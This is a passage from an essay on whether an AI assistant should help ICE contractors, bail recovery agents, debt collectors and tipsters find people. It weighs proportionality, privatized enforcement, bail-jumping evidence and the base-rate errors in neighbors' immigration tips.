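A letter telling him to report for removal would be less intrusive, but such letters have a poor record. In 2003, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that ICE's predecessor had removed 92 percent of people with final orders who were in detention, but only 13 percent of those who were not. The figures are old, and they partly reflect how little the agency did to find people. Still, ICE could reasonably say that a letter would not be an adequate substitute for an arrest.

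The balance depends on facts missing from the request. If the man arrived last year, has no family in the country and lost his case after a full hearing, ICE has a strong claim and his is fairly weak. But if he has lived in Ohio for fifteen years and has two children in school, finding him could leave his family without its home.

Often nobody, not even an immigration judge, has weighed the reasons for removing a person against the harm it would do. The historian Mae Ngai writes in Boston Review that US immigration authorities once weighed the seriousness of a person's offense against length of residence and family ties, but that laws passed in 1996 made removal mandatory in nearly all cases of unauthorized presence. That slightly overstates the change, because some people who have lived in the country for ten years can still ask a judge to cancel their removal. But they have to show exceptional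 hardship to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident, and Congress caps these grants at 4,000 a year.

The assistant therefore needs a rule for cases where it doesn't know enough. In human rights law, the government has to justify an intrusion, so unresolved doubt counts against it. The same rule makes sense here because wrongly declining is much easier to correct than wrongly helping. ICE can find the man next month by other means if the assistant wrongly declines, but he may be in another country before anyone notices that it wrongly helped. Given only the facts in request A, the assistant should decline to look for his address. Someone who gives more weight to ICE's judgment could reasonably reach the opposite answer, and the contractor's employee could change the balance by adding facts, such as a recent conviction for a serious assault.

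If he has a pending asylum claim, the answer becomes a much clearer no. If the claim is still before an immigration judge, he normally has no final order yet, so the contractor's file is wrong. If he missed his hearing and has properly asked the judge to reopen the case, the law generally bars his removal until the judge rules. ICE may still be able to detain him, but it can't yet remove him, which is the purpose of the search.

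The worst case is also much worse, because he could be sent back to people who want to kill him. Miller, who defends immigration control, makes an exception for refugees with valid claims. Carens acknowledges that many claims fail, and immigration courts are slow, so declining to help could benefit someone with a weak case for years. That matters, but helping to return a refugee to his persecutors would be worse.

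### Request B: the woman who missed court

Getting a defendant to court is an important aim, and finding her would serve it directly. It doesn't matter much that the bondsman mainly wants to avoid losing $9,000.

The request fails at the necessity step, at least for now. Nothing in it suggests that anyone has told her about a new court date or asked why she missed the last one. As Sawyer argued, many people who miss court forgot, and most soon return. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, by Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020), found that text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21 percent in New York City. The study tested reminders sent before a court date, not messages to people who had already missed one. But the recovery agent has the names of her relatives and could easily ask one of them to pass on a message.

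The assistant should offer to write that message and hold off on looking for her. If she ignores several messages and the bondsman's deadline is near, a search becomes easier to justify. Whether it is justified would then depend heavily on the charge. If the charge is shoplifting, spending weeks in jail and pleading guilty to get out could easily do more harm than the missed hearing did.

If she were instead charged with stabbing a former boyfriend, who is due to testify against her, the case for finding her would be much stronger. The search would now also be meant to protect him, and a friendly message might give her time to threaten him or leave the state. The charge is still only an accusation, but a court deciding on bail would also take it seriously.

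The violent charge also makes it even more dangerous for the recovery agent to force his way into her sister's house. Courts commonly issue arrest warrants for people who miss court, so a less risky route is probably available. The assistant could help him organize what he knows and take it to the police that day. The charge is therefore a stronger reason to find her than to help him seize her himself.

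### Request C: the man who owes $1,800

Collecting a valid debt is a legitimate aim, since borrowing would be harder if nobody had to repay. An address would help the collector achieve it.

Sending a letter is less intrusive than searching for the man. The post office generally forwards first-class mail for a year after someone files a change of address, so a letter sent to his old home may reach him without the collector learning where he lives. If he answers and agrees to pay, nobody needs to search. If the collector sues, an accurate address can protect the man as well as the collector, because he is better off receiving the court papers than learning about the case when money is taken from his wages.

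On balance, the assistant should help. The likely harm is months of reduced pay, which is serious for someone on a low income but reversible, and he can dispute the debt before his pay is reduced. The assistant should first suggest a letter and, if that fails, help with an ordinary address check. Searching his relatives' social media accounts would be hard to justify for an $1,800 debt.

If a debt is past its legal time limit, which is between three and six years in most states, the CFPB's Regulation F forbids a debt collector to sue or threaten to sue over it. In most states the collector may still ask for payment, but the debtor is free to ignore the request, so the enforcement interest in finding him is weaker. The harm can also be greater, because in many states even a small payment restarts the time limit. A debtor who sends $20 to be left alone could then be sued for the rest.

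Old debts also come with old records, so the collector is more likely to reach a stranger. The assistant should no longer look for the debtor's current address. It could still help draft a letter to the last known address if the letter clearly states that the collector can't sue.

### Can anyone compare these harms?

A common objection to proportionality is that the things being weighed have no common unit. In *Proportionality* (2012), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, counts this among the main arguments against the test. It isn't obvious what it would mean for a nation's control over its membership to be worth more or less than two children's life with their father. The units in the formula above make this comparison look easier than it is.

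But much of the test doesn't need a common unit. We can see that the recovery agent could send a message first, or that a collector gains little from the address of someone he can't sue, without measuring how bad a week in jail is. People can also often rank harms without measuring them. Most would agree that sending a refugee back to be tortured is worse than delaying a removal, even if they couldn't say how many times worse.

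The objection is strongest in cases like request A with no added facts. Two careful people could agree about everything that will happen to the man and still disagree about whether to find him, because one agrees with Miller and the other with Carens. Reed's defense of the structured test is modest and seems right. He writes that breaking the assessment into steps can make value judgments "more explicit", which at least lets other people see and criticize them. An assistant that helped with every lawful search would still be making the comparison, because it would be treating the harm to the man's children as never enough to change the answer.

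### Does an assistant know enough to weigh anything?

An assistant that has only the requester's short description doesn't know whether the man in request A has children or whether the woman in request B is hiding from someone, and the enforcer may not know either.

An AI company could do most of the weighing in advance by using the evidence about deportation, detention and debt to set a default for each kind of search. The assistant would depart from the default only when the conversation contained a good reason to. Reed stresses that a general rule can be proportionate even if it produces some hard individual cases. Using defaults is more predictable than asking a model to imagine a stranger's family life, but the defaults will sometimes be wrong, for example about a debtor whose lost wages lead to an eviction.

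Another response is to let someone who knows the facts record them before any search begins. The US government has done this for decades in the Federal Parent Locator Service, whose purposes include finding parents who owe child support. One of its databases has personal and financial data on nearly every working American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Directory of New Hires* (2025). A former data director at the agency that oversees the service told ProPublica that it is the government's most powerful system for finding people.

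A system like this could easily help a violent man find the woman who left him. Almost 40 percent of custodial parents in the child support program have experienced domestic violence involving the other parent, according to the Office of Child Support Services' *Policies to Promote Safety and Economic Stability for Survivors of Domestic Violence* (2025). The law therefore restricts who can search and for what purposes, and adds a separate check for danger.

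The check works through a marker called the Family Violence Indicator. A state adds it to a person's record if a court has issued a protective order, or if the state has reason to believe that releasing information could cause physical or emotional harm. Survivors don't have to prove abuse with legal documents, and the federal office recommends that states accept a spoken statement. Once the marker is in place, the statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Federal Parent Locator Service*, requires the government to withhold the information from everyone except a court or its agent. An authorized person who asks for it learns that there is evidence of violence or abuse and that only a court can receive the details. The court then decides whether passing them on could be harmful, and must withhold them if so.

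This design removes much of the guesswork about whether a requester is dangerous, because the person at risk has already warned the state before the clerk receives a request. A flag is easy to get, but a mistaken one does limited damage because a court can still release the address and the child support case can continue in the meantime. For example, an agency can use its own address for insurance papers and forward them to the protected parent, so the other parent never sees where she lives.

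The statute also sets a simple harm threshold for debt collection. The Department of Education can use the employment database to pursue defaulted student loans only from borrowers who earn more than $16,000 a year. Congress evidently decided finding the poorest borrowers wasn't worth it. An AI company could adopt similar thresholds for small or old debts.

An assistant can't copy the whole system. It has no register of people in danger, and one would be a very attractive target for the people they fear. It also has no court to send hard cases to. And the flag covers family violence, so it wouldn't protect the man in request A unless he were a survivor. The assistant can still copy the easier part of the design by treating a credible sign of danger as enough to withhold an address and offering to help with a forwarded letter or court delivery instead.

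Even the federal child support locator service may not stay restricted to the uses the law allows. In March 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Homeland Security had asked for access to the entire service, including the registry that identifies victims of domestic violence and lists their addresses. According to Alvarez (2026) in *Homeland Security pushes for access to restricted federal database on child support*, the department replied that it was "NOT currently seeking" access, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the service, said that the responsible agency had received no request. Former officials told Alvarez that the law does not allow the service to be used for immigration enforcement. ProPublica's sources said that Homeland Security believes other statutes override that limit.

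Vicki Turetsky, who ran the child support program from 2009 to 2016, warned that employers who feared immigration raids would consider not reporting new hires. If they stopped, the program would find fewer parents who owe support, and children would lose money. In *The Rights of Irregular Migrants* (2008), Carens makes a similar argument for a "firewall". If hospitals, schools or police pass information to immigration officers, people stop using services they have a right to. An assistant could respect that firewall by refusing to use a hospital record or a crime victim's report to find someone for ICE, even if it would search property records.

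## Should government agents get more help than bounty hunters and debt collectors?

Suppose an ICE officer and a bounty hunter each want an address to take someone into custody, and the likely harm is about the same. Some people would rather help the officer because he works for the public, while others would be warier of him because the government has more power to misuse what it learns. Anthropic leans toward the first view in one respect, since it offers to adjust its restrictions for governments but not for private searchers.

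### Why the state might deserve more help

The simplest argument for giving government agents more help is that the public has more control over them. The Constitution limits how an ICE officer can search and arrest, judges can order his agency to change its methods, and voters can replace the politicians who direct it. Voters have no similar control over a bondsman. The woman in request B could at least choose which bondsman to sign with, but her sister, whose home he may want to enter, had no say in that choice.

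In *The Case Against Privatization*, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that private parties can't carry out some government decisions at all, however well they perform. On their view, if a company locks a man up on the state's orders, the state hasn't punished him, because punishment expresses the public's condemnation and a company can't condemn anyone on the public's behalf.

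*What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026), a critical review of their later book, explains when they think an official's act counts as the public's own. In their view, every order leaves gaps, which the official must fill by deferring to the public's view of the job, not just using his own judgment. To do this, he must belong to a community of officials who work out together what the public interest requires. Politicians must also be able to step in and change how that community works.

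Cordelli's *The Privatized State*, a work of political philosophy, starts from Kant's idea that a free person isn't subject to anyone else's private will. On this view, only institutions that act for everyone can settle people's rights without subjecting them to someone's private will. Laws leave much to the people who apply them, so those people must also act for public reasons, and Cordelli thinks private firms are badly placed to do so.

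Cordelli's example, which Volokh recounts, is WorkOpts, a firm that states hired to deliver welfare services. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10 percent of them in jobs, while its parent company required an 8 percent profit. Caseworkers ended up spending far less time on each person. WorkOpts met its contracts on paper, but she argues that it wasn't acting in the government's name, because its managers interpreted their duties with profit in mind.

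Similarly, in Request A, ICE can tell a contractor's employee to find a man, but it can't tell her in advance how long to spend on every doubtful match or when to stop questioning his neighbors. If her firm earns a bonus for speed, she may decide these things differently from a salaried official.

It is less clear that either theory is a reason for an assistant to help ICE more, because both seem to apply better to arresting people than to finding them. Dorfman and Harel don't give a complete list of acts that only officials can perform, but their main examples are punishment and war. Removal isn't legally a punishment, and looking up an address is not much like either example. Cordelli is concerned with decisions that change people's rights, such as who must leave the country, and a skip tracer doesn't make those.

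They may even count against using an assistant. An AI company is a private firm, and its model doesn't belong to any community of officials. If ICE lets the model decide which of five addresses is right, it hands over some of the judgment that, on this view, officials should exercise themselves. This suggests that ICE should do its own searching rather than get more help from private companies.

A rule that favors governments would also have to cover every government or explain which ones it excludes. Dorfman and Harel don't count someone as a public official just because a state employs him. Volokh points out that, on their definition, officials who enforce the law for their own benefit in a corrupt, authoritarian country aren't acting for the public. The people who used Claude for surveillance in Mali, China and Iran had links to governments, but few of us would want an assistant to trust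 them more for that reason.

### Why the state might deserve less help

The state can usually do more harm with an address than a bounty hunter or debt collector can. ICE can detain the man in request A for months and send him to another country, while the collector in request C can at worst take part of a man's pay, and only after winning in court. ICE's skip tracing program could also cover 1.5 million people, far more than any bondsman has as clients.

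The government also has sources that private searchers lack. Since January 2025, the federal office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children has given ICE more than 460,000 leads about children, potential sponsors and members of their households. Reuters connected these leads to more than 12,000 arrests, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Introduce 'No Kids as Bait Act'*. Janoski (2026) reports in *ICE taps GEO Group subsidiary to track immigrants in $121 million deal* that ICE also has information-sharing agreements with other agencies, including the tax authorities. Its investigations branch runs a national program that gathers location data from GPS devices and cellular networks, according to Biometric Update's *ICE contract reveals nationwide architecture behind HSI's National Tracking Program*. Officers can enter a warrant's dates in that system so that a tracker stops collecting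 data when the warrant expires.

If ICE needs an assistant less than a bondsman does, refusing ICE harms the public less, but it also does less to protect anyone. But ICE has hired 14 firms to look for people it couldn't find with its own data. Those firms have no access to ICE's systems, so an assistant might add a lot to their searches.

Federal officers are also hard to sue because they can claim immunity and move state cases to federal court. In October 2026, ProPublica reported that immigration agents had detained more than 500 US citizens in warrantless arrests during Trump's second term. Some of these arrests may have been lawful, and DHS denies arresting citizens.

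A House Democrat responded with a bill that would remove the officers' immunity in such cases. According to IBTimes UK's *ICE Detention Bill Proposes $500,000 for Wrongfully Held US Citizens*, a citizen who sued and won would receive $500,000, plus $100,000 for each additional day in detention. The bill isn't law, and it wouldn't help the man in request A because he isn't a citizen.

Private searchers have fewer defenses against lawsuits than government agents do, and some also risk losing a license. However, if someone wins a judgment against a recovery agent who works alone, the agent may have too little money to pay it.

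### Evidence from bail jumping

If public status made people better at this work, we might expect police to do better than bounty hunters at returning defendants who miss court. The best-known comparison, *The Fugitive* by the economists Helland and Tabarrok (2004), uses federal records of felony defendants in large American counties from 1988 to 1996.

About 17 percent of defendants released on commercial bonds missed court, compared with 26 percent of those released on their own recognizance (a promise to return). Among those who missed court, 21 percent of defendants on commercial bonds and 32 percent of those on recognizance were still at large a year later. At these rates, if courts released 1,000 people each way, about 36 of those on commercial bonds and 83 of those on recognizance would still be at large after a year.

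These groups differ in other ways, because judges decide who must post bail and bondsmen decide whom to accept. Helland and Tabarrok therefore estimated each defendant's chance of getting each kind of release, using the charge, criminal record, past missed court dates, age, sex, county and a few other details. They then matched defendants who had almost the same chance but got different kinds of release. After matching, those on commercial bonds were 28 percent less likely to miss court than those released on recognizance. Among defendants who missed court, those on commercial bonds were 53 percent less likely to stay at large for more than a year.

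The 28 percent figure applies only to the comparison with release on recognizance. Defendants who paid their full bail in cash came to court about as reliably as those with a bondsman, which suggests that having money at stake matters whether or not a bounty hunter might come looking. The better evidence for bounty hunters is that, after missing a court date, defendants on commercial bonds were 64 percent less likely to remain fugitives than those who had paid cash.

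Matching can't correct for differences that the records leave out. Judges may consider a defendant's family ties, job and finances, and the economists' model included none of these. They checked for hidden differences in several ways. For example, they reasoned that riskier defendants would also be rearrested more often, but found almost no difference in rearrests between matched defendants released on commercial bonds and those released on recognizance.

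They also studied people who were free on recognizance when police arrested them for a second crime. Among those who got a commercial bond the second time, fewer than 2 percent became fugitives on the first charge, compared with 8 percent of those released on recognizance again. But the commercial bond group had only 134 people, and judges and bondsmen had again chosen who got which kind of release.

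Helland and Tabarrok's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that bounty hunters, not public police, are "the true long arms of the law". Their main results depend on whether a defendant came back, not on who brought him back, so they don't settle Sawyer's claim that police return more people than bondsmen do. The police were also hardly trying in many places. Baltimore had 54,000 unserved arrest warrants in 1999, and one man in Cincinnati had 33 warrants pending against him. A police unit with the time and a good reason to look for these people might have done as well as the bondsmen.

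The study didn't measure harm to other people either, so a bounty hunter who broke down the door of the wrong home before finding the right man would still count as a success.

Later critics have mostly attacked money bail as a whole. In *Asymmetric Subsidies and Bail Crisis*, Duffy and Hynes quote the law professor Sandra Mayson, who calls money bail "a system that conditions liberty on wealth", and another professor, Russell Gold, who argues that it detains too many people who aren't dangerous and releases some who are. Both criticisms could be right even if bounty hunters are very good at finding people.

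The New York City study of text message reminders found a 21 percent drop in missed court dates, not far below Helland and Tabarrok's 28 percent, although the two studies covered different defendants. If text messages can achieve most of the same reduction, there is less need for someone to chase people.

*The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement*, a newer paper, found less violent crime where a university's private police patrolled in a large American city, though the effect seemed to take time to appear. Patrolling a neighborhood is very different from finding a fugitive, but here too private enforcers seem to have done their job well.

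### Firms that search for ICE

Searches by ICE's contractors are hard to classify as government or private work. ICE decides whom to look for, but a private firm searches for them and profits from it.

Critics call these firms bounty hunters. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to DHS in November 2025 that paying contractors for performance was "essentially bounty hunting" and gave coercive power to people with little oversight. Lori Nessel, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told Janoski that it was bounty hunting "minus the ability to actually physically detain someone".

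Nessel's description is closer to the facts. Bail recovery agents earn nothing unless they bring someone back, whereas ICE planned to pay its contractors a fixed price per case plus bonuses. But the comparison is partly fair, because the bonuses reward firms for finding people quickly.

ICE says incentive pay encourages contractors to prioritize "accuracy, efficiency, and professionalism". IBTimes UK's *Trump's ICE Gives Deportation Contractor $1.28B Deal* reports that ICE cited heavier demands and too few employees as its reasons for hiring private staff to coordinate deportation flights. A staff shortage probably helps explain the skip tracing contracts too, though it is a better reason to hire contractors than to pay them bonuses.

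The administration may also want ICE to be less visible. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin told senators he would like ICE officers to spend less time on the "front line", according to The Marshall Project's *DHS Paying Local Police Millions in Quieter Approach to Immigration Enforcement*. Contractors in ordinary clothes attract less attention than officers in marked vests and are harder for the public to watch.

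When ICE and a contractor share the work, each can blame the other. CSI Aviation, which runs the deportation flights, faces a lawsuit over planes that took Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador in 2025. It argues that ICE chose who boarded, and the court hasn't decided whether that is a defense. A skip tracing firm could also say that ICE chose whom to arrest, while ICE could say that the firm supplied the wrong address.

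Still, a firm may be easier to sue than an officer. Federal prisoners can't sue a private prison company for damages under the Constitution, but Volokh notes that this is because they can sue it under ordinary state law. If a contractor's investigator harasses a family, they might have a similar claim.

Working for the government can also free a private firm from rules that normally apply to it. The FDCPA covers debts from consumer transactions, so its limits on collectors probably don't apply to immigration fines. The debt collectors who pursue these fines work for Customs and Border Protection, another DHS agency, which lets them keep some of the charges they add. Terpstra and colleagues describe a man in Maryland whom DHS fined $1.8 million for ignoring a 1996 deportation order. A collector's bill added more than $500,000 in administrative costs. The agency says it is making sure people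 meet their legal obligations.

### GEO Group as locator and jailer

The private prison company GEO Group runs detention centers for ICE, and its subsidiary BI Incorporated searches for immigrants under the skip tracing program. The Intercept points out that the government can therefore pay GEO both to find someone and to imprison him.

BI also supplies ICE with ankle monitors. The number of immigrants wearing them rose from 17,000 in 2025 to 54,000 in 2026, according to Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*. DHS says it uses them because they are more accurate than a phone app, not for financial reasons. GEO was ICE's largest contractor in 2025, with more than $800 million in business, according to Bloomberg's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group's Surveillance Work* (2026).

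In an invented example, BI earns $150 for each address, and one address in four leads to an arrest. ICE sends a third of the people it arrests to GEO's detention centers, where GEO earns $150 a day per person for an average of 40 days. Each address then brings GEO an average of $500 in detention revenue, more than three times what BI earned for finding it. A ban on bonuses wouldn't remove this incentive.

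The incentive may make GEO more careful about the man's address, since an outdated one won't help it fill a detention bed. But GEO has no financial reason to notice that a removal order is out of date, because the man could still spend weeks in detention while his lawyer sorts it out.

GEO can do only a limited amount about this because ICE decides whom to arrest and where to hold them. GEO's chairman, George Zoley, called the contract "a testament to the high-quality solutions" that BI has provided to ICE for more than 21 years. He may be right about the quality, but that doesn't address the conflict of interest.

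Three of the skip tracing firms also have ICE contracts to check on migrant children, according to *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (Isenberg, 2026). A family that opens the door for a welfare check may not realize that the same company looks for adults whom ICE wants to deport.

### The Prince proposal and the bill against bounty hunters

Private companies could have had a much larger role. In February 2025, Politico reported that a group led by Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater, had sent the White House a plan for mass deportation. The plan included camps on military bases, a fleet of 100 planes and a skip tracing team. The group also wanted to give 10,000 private citizens the powers of immigration officers, and to pay a cash reward for each immigrant held by a state or local officer.

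WIRED later noted that ICE's request for skip tracing services closely resembled part of this plan, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. The resemblance doesn't prove that ICE got the idea from Prince, since skip tracing is an old trade. Unlike private citizens under the most radical part of Prince's plan, ICE's contractors have no power to make the arrest in request A.

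Krishnamoorthi wants to end the contracts altogether. In January 2026, he introduced in the U.S. Congress the *No Private Bounty Hunters for Immigration Enforcement Act* (2026). It would:

- Bar DHS from paying anyone outside the government for skip tracing, surveillance or location verification in civil immigration enforcement, and make it cancel existing contracts.
- Forbid the use of federal money to pay private firms per person or by bonus for locating someone "subject to a civil immigration detainer".
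- Require DHS's inspector general to audit the department's contracts within 30 days.

The ban on contracts is very broad because the bill defines skip tracing as locating someone with an address, employment data, social media or other personal data. That would cover request A whether the employee used an assistant or a phone book. The bill exempts some data analysis tools, but only from the limit on bonuses, so the exemption wouldn't let contractors use AI to find people.

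Read literally, the bill's limit on bonuses would miss most of the people skip tracers look for. Detainers are for people already in jail, so someone ICE is still looking for usually won't have one. The bill's ban on contracts would cover these people anyway.

The bill also depends heavily on the difference between public and private searchers. ICE's own officers could still look for the same man and might be able to use the same AI model. The limit on bonuses applies only to private entities, so ICE could keep rewarding local police for finding people.

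The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Krishnamoorthi introduced it and had taken no further action by May 2026, according to LegiList's bill-tracking page, *No Private Bounty Hunters for Immigration Enforcement Act*. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, which should improve the chances of a new version, but President Trump could still veto it.

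### Accountability instead of status

A third view is that an assistant should give more weight to who can hold searchers accountable, what they get paid for, and whether anyone checks their work than to whether they are public or private.

A public agency can evidently have much the same incentive as a private contractor. According to an analysis of a leaked ICE ledger described by The Marshall Project, ICE paid or set aside more than $170 million in incentives to local police for "the successful location of illegal aliens provided by ICE". However, Mark Johnson, an Oklahoma police chief whose officers do immigration work, denies that the number of people they detain shapes his department's budget.

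Volokh's general argument for this view is that governments can write public duties into a contract and legislatures can impose them by law. If a contractor has a bad incentive, a better contract might remove it. ICE has started to do this with the human review rules in its November 2026 draft for intelligence analysts.

Even Dorfman and Harel accept that a private firm's employees could in principle count as public officials, though the employees would have to give up the firm's own purposes and defer to the state in everything that concerns the job. Dorfman and Harel call this case "fantastic", and they may be right about for-profit firms. But if it is possible at all, whether someone counts as a public official depends on whether they defer to the state in this way, not on who employs them.

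Cordelli replies that an agency that hires others to do a job gradually forgets how to do it and loses the ability to supervise them. It may then have to hire someone else to supervise them. This seems a real risk for ICE, which has to judge thousands of addresses a month from firms that choose their own tools. Even a contract with excellent safeguards may not help much if nobody at the agency can tell whether the firm is following them.

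In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), Dorfman and Harel also worry that widespread contracting weakens citizens' sense of shared responsibility for what the government does. Volokh replies that people can watch a contractor more closely than they ever watched a public agency, so whether they do is an empirical question. The attention ICE's skip tracing firms have received supports his argument.

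The table scores the three enforcers from 0 to 2 on five features. Higher scores mean more reason to trust the searcher. The scores don't include the harm to the person sought, which is greatest in request A.

| Feature | Request A: ICE contractor | Request B: bail recovery agent | Request C: debt collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check of the claim | 1: usually an immigration judge, but perhaps without the man present | 1: a court knows she missed the date, but perhaps not why | 0: none until the collector sues |
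| Pay that rewards being right | 1: ICE planned bonuses for accuracy, but also for speed | 1: no pay for the wrong person, but a deadline to meet | 1: a letter to the wrong person earns nothing, but costs little |
| Review before serious harm | 1: ICE officers decide on the arrest, usually without a judge | 0: the agent can find and seize her himself | 2: a court must rule before he loses wages |
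| Remedy for mistakes | 1: perhaps a claim against the firm, but a weak one against officers | 1: a lawsuit or loss of license, depending on the state | 2: damages and lawyer's fees |
| Visibility to outsiders | 0: contracts and error rates are secret | 1: licensing records in some states | 1: regulators collect complaints |
| **Total out of 10** | **4** | **4** | **6** |

These scores are rough judgments, and any of them could reasonably be a point higher or lower. The debt collector has no public authority but ranks first, mainly because he must go through a court to get the debtor's wages. If he were collecting an immigration fine for the government, he would probably lose most of that lead.

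Differences within each group can matter as much as differences between groups. A recovery agent in Texas, which has strict rules, deserves a better score than one in a state with few rules. An ICE officer would gain one point for being on a salary and another for working under review rules like those in the November draft. He would lose a point because he is harder to sue than a firm, for a total of 5, slightly more than the contractor.

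So an assistant shouldn't give government agents more help just because they work for the government. Public status is a useful clue mainly when it comes with steady pay, review and courts that can step in. Anthropic's tests for making an exception for a government, such as how much independent oversight it faces, are sensible and could reasonably be applied to a bail company or a collection firm too.

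## Should an assistant help someone report a suspected undocumented immigrant?

A man who suspects that his neighbor is undocumented, meaning in the country without legal permission, can report his suspicion to ICE and ask an assistant to help. The neighbor doesn't owe him money or a court appearance, and the man doesn't have a government list to work from, as ICE's paid contractors do.

### What happens to a tip

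ICE takes tips through a toll-free number and an online form, which people can use anonymously. The agency tells them it won't report back on what happens, and it may pay for information but doesn't promise to. A claim that it pays $750 for each immigrant is false, according to PolitiFact.

ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a public notice about changes to the tip form, describes how the agency handles a tip. An analyst looks up the reported person in immigration and law enforcement databases, writes a report, and refers the lead to the office responsible for that area. In *Supporting Statement A*, which justifies the form to the White House budget office, ICE estimates it will receive 515,358 tips a year. Each takes about half an hour to process, at a total cost of about $22 million.

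ICE now expects nearly four times as many responses to its tip form as the 139,381 it expected in 2020. Much of the growth probably comes from police and from people who prefer a web form, so it doesn't mean that nearly four times as many people are informing on their neighbors. ICE changed the form in December 2025 because more police officers were using it, and one new field has room for where and when a jail will release someone. The telephone line reportedly gets about 15,000 calls a month (Marcus, *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE*). That would be 180,000 a year, barely more than the 172,500 callers that ICE (2012) counted in one year more than a decade ago.

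*AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's inventory of AI uses, describes a Palantir system that has been running since May 2025. The system uses a commercial language model to write a short English summary of each web tip and suggest a category from a fixed list. DHS says this helps analysts reach urgent tips sooner, which seems likely, and classifies the system as "not high-impact".

The model doesn't judge whether a tip is true, but the analyst sees its summary before the details. Suppose someone writes, "I think she's illegal because she never speaks English." If the model summarizes this as a report of an undocumented neighbor, it leaves out the most useful fact in the tip, which is how weak the reason is. An assistant that tidied up the tip before the person sent it could remove the reason too, and then the analyst couldn't find it even by reading the full tip.

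### How many tips lead to an arrest

ICE says it doesn't intend to publish statistics from the form, so the best figures on how often reports lead to arrests or removals are British and fairly old. The UK's Home Office recorded over 75,000 allegations in 2013. By the end of February 2014, these had led to over 4,000 arrests and almost 1,000 removals, according to the chief inspector of borders in *An inspection of the Intelligence Management System* (Vine, 2014). That is about five arrests and one removal for every 100 allegations. The removal rate may have been somewhat higher, because Home Office figures show 1,549 removals after arrests linked to such information in the first nine months of 2013 alone.

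The other 95 tips weren't necessarily false. Some were duplicates, and the Home Office considered others too minor to pursue. But many of the 125 allegations that Vine examined individually contained too little information to act on. Staff found in their own records that seven of the people reported had permission to stay, and correctly closed those cases.

Nine of the 125 cases went to enforcement teams, who made three arrests. None of the three had left the country by April 2014. Two had claimed asylum, and the third had applied to stay because of a relationship that the Home Office didn't know about. Whoever reported them presumably didn't know about these claims either.

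### Paying people to report

In early 2025, legislators in two states proposed rewards for tips. Mississippi's *House Bill 1484* (Keen, 2025) would have certified bounty hunters to find undocumented immigrants and let bail agents join the program. It would have paid bounty hunters $1,000 for each person they caught, and residents the same amount if their information led to an arrest and removal. The bill died in committee two weeks after Keen filed it, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

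Missouri's Senate Bill 72 similarly offered $1,000 to anyone whose report led to an arrest and imprisonment, according to the text published by the Missouri Senate. KCUR (2025) reported that accusers could stay anonymous and that the bill set no penalty for reporting someone who was in the country legally. KSMU's *Missouri House speaker says 'bounty hunter' immigration bill has little chance* (2025) reports that the Republican House speaker said his members had no interest in the bill. It had failed by the end of the session in May, according to the Missouri Catholic Conference's *2025 Missouri Immigration Bills* (2025).

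A reward with no penalty for mistakes encourages people to guess. If one in 20 tips, roughly the British arrest rate, earned the $1,000, each tip would still be worth $50 on average. ICE estimates that its own tip form takes 11 minutes to fill in.

ICERAID, an app that appeared around the same time, promised to pay for reports in its own cryptocurrency. According to the Miami Herald, its website read, "The more images and locations you upload and validate, the more $RAID you earn." Enrique Tarrio, the former leader of the far-right Proud Boys, promoted it. L33tz's *ICERAID* found that the app also listed James Boasberg, a federal judge who had blocked deportation flights, for "obstruction of justice". Investors were already asking for their money back. There is no evidence that the app ever paid anyone for a report, according to Fast Feed's *This ICE-snitching app is actually promoting a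 meme coin*, a summary of a technology news story. An assistant should mention that first when someone asks how to earn money this way.

### What a private person can know

Immigration status depends on government records that neighbors can't see. Someone may know part of the story, for example because a neighbor says he overstayed a visa, but that neighbor may since have married a citizen or applied for asylum. Most people know much less and rely on cues such as appearance, accent or occupation.

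The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose 4 percent of residents are undocumented, and that some cue fits 80 percent of them but only 10 percent of everyone else. In a town of 1,000 people, 40 are undocumented and the cue fits 32 of them. It also fits 96 of the other 960. The cue therefore picks out 128 people, of whom 32, or 25 percent, are undocumented:

(0.04 × 0.80) / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 0.25

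So three out of four people the cue flags are in the country legally, even though it sounds quite accurate, because people in the country legally far outnumber those who are undocumented. For most of the flagged people to be undocumented, the cue would have to fit fewer than about one in 30 of the people in the country legally.

Speaking Spanish doesn't come close to that in much of the country. Tens of millions of people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, and most of them are citizens. Puerto Ricans, for example, are citizens by birth. Appearance is no better, since children usually look like their parents whatever their citizenship. Combining cues helps less than people expect because the same people tend to have several of them. For example, someone who already knows that a man speaks Spanish learns little more from his surname.

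These cues are also unfair, because the mistakes fall almost entirely on citizens and legal residents who share an ethnicity or a language with the people sought, while an Irish visitor who has overstayed his visa attracts no attention. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that looking Mexican wasn't enough by itself to justify stopping a car, though officers could count it among other factors. In September 2025, the Court also paused an order that had kept agents in Los Angeles from making stops based only on ethnicity, language, location and type of work. The law thus leaves officers some room to use these cues, but that doesn't make the cues any more accurate for a neighbor, who has no training and no records to check them against.

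Some people who call tip lines have very little evidence. The comedian Ben Palmer set up a fake tip line and received hundreds of calls, according to *A comedian launched a fake DHS tip line to report undocumented immigrants* (Garsd, 2026). One man wanted a stranger deported for looking at his girlfriend in a Walmart. Another caller reported a supermarket worker who didn't speak English but had walked her to the water she was looking for, according to The Washington Post's *Nashville comic’s fake ICE tip line exposes teachers reporting kids*. Palmer can't confirm who his callers are, and as a comedian he has good reason to post the most outrageous calls, so his clips don't show what a typical tip is like.

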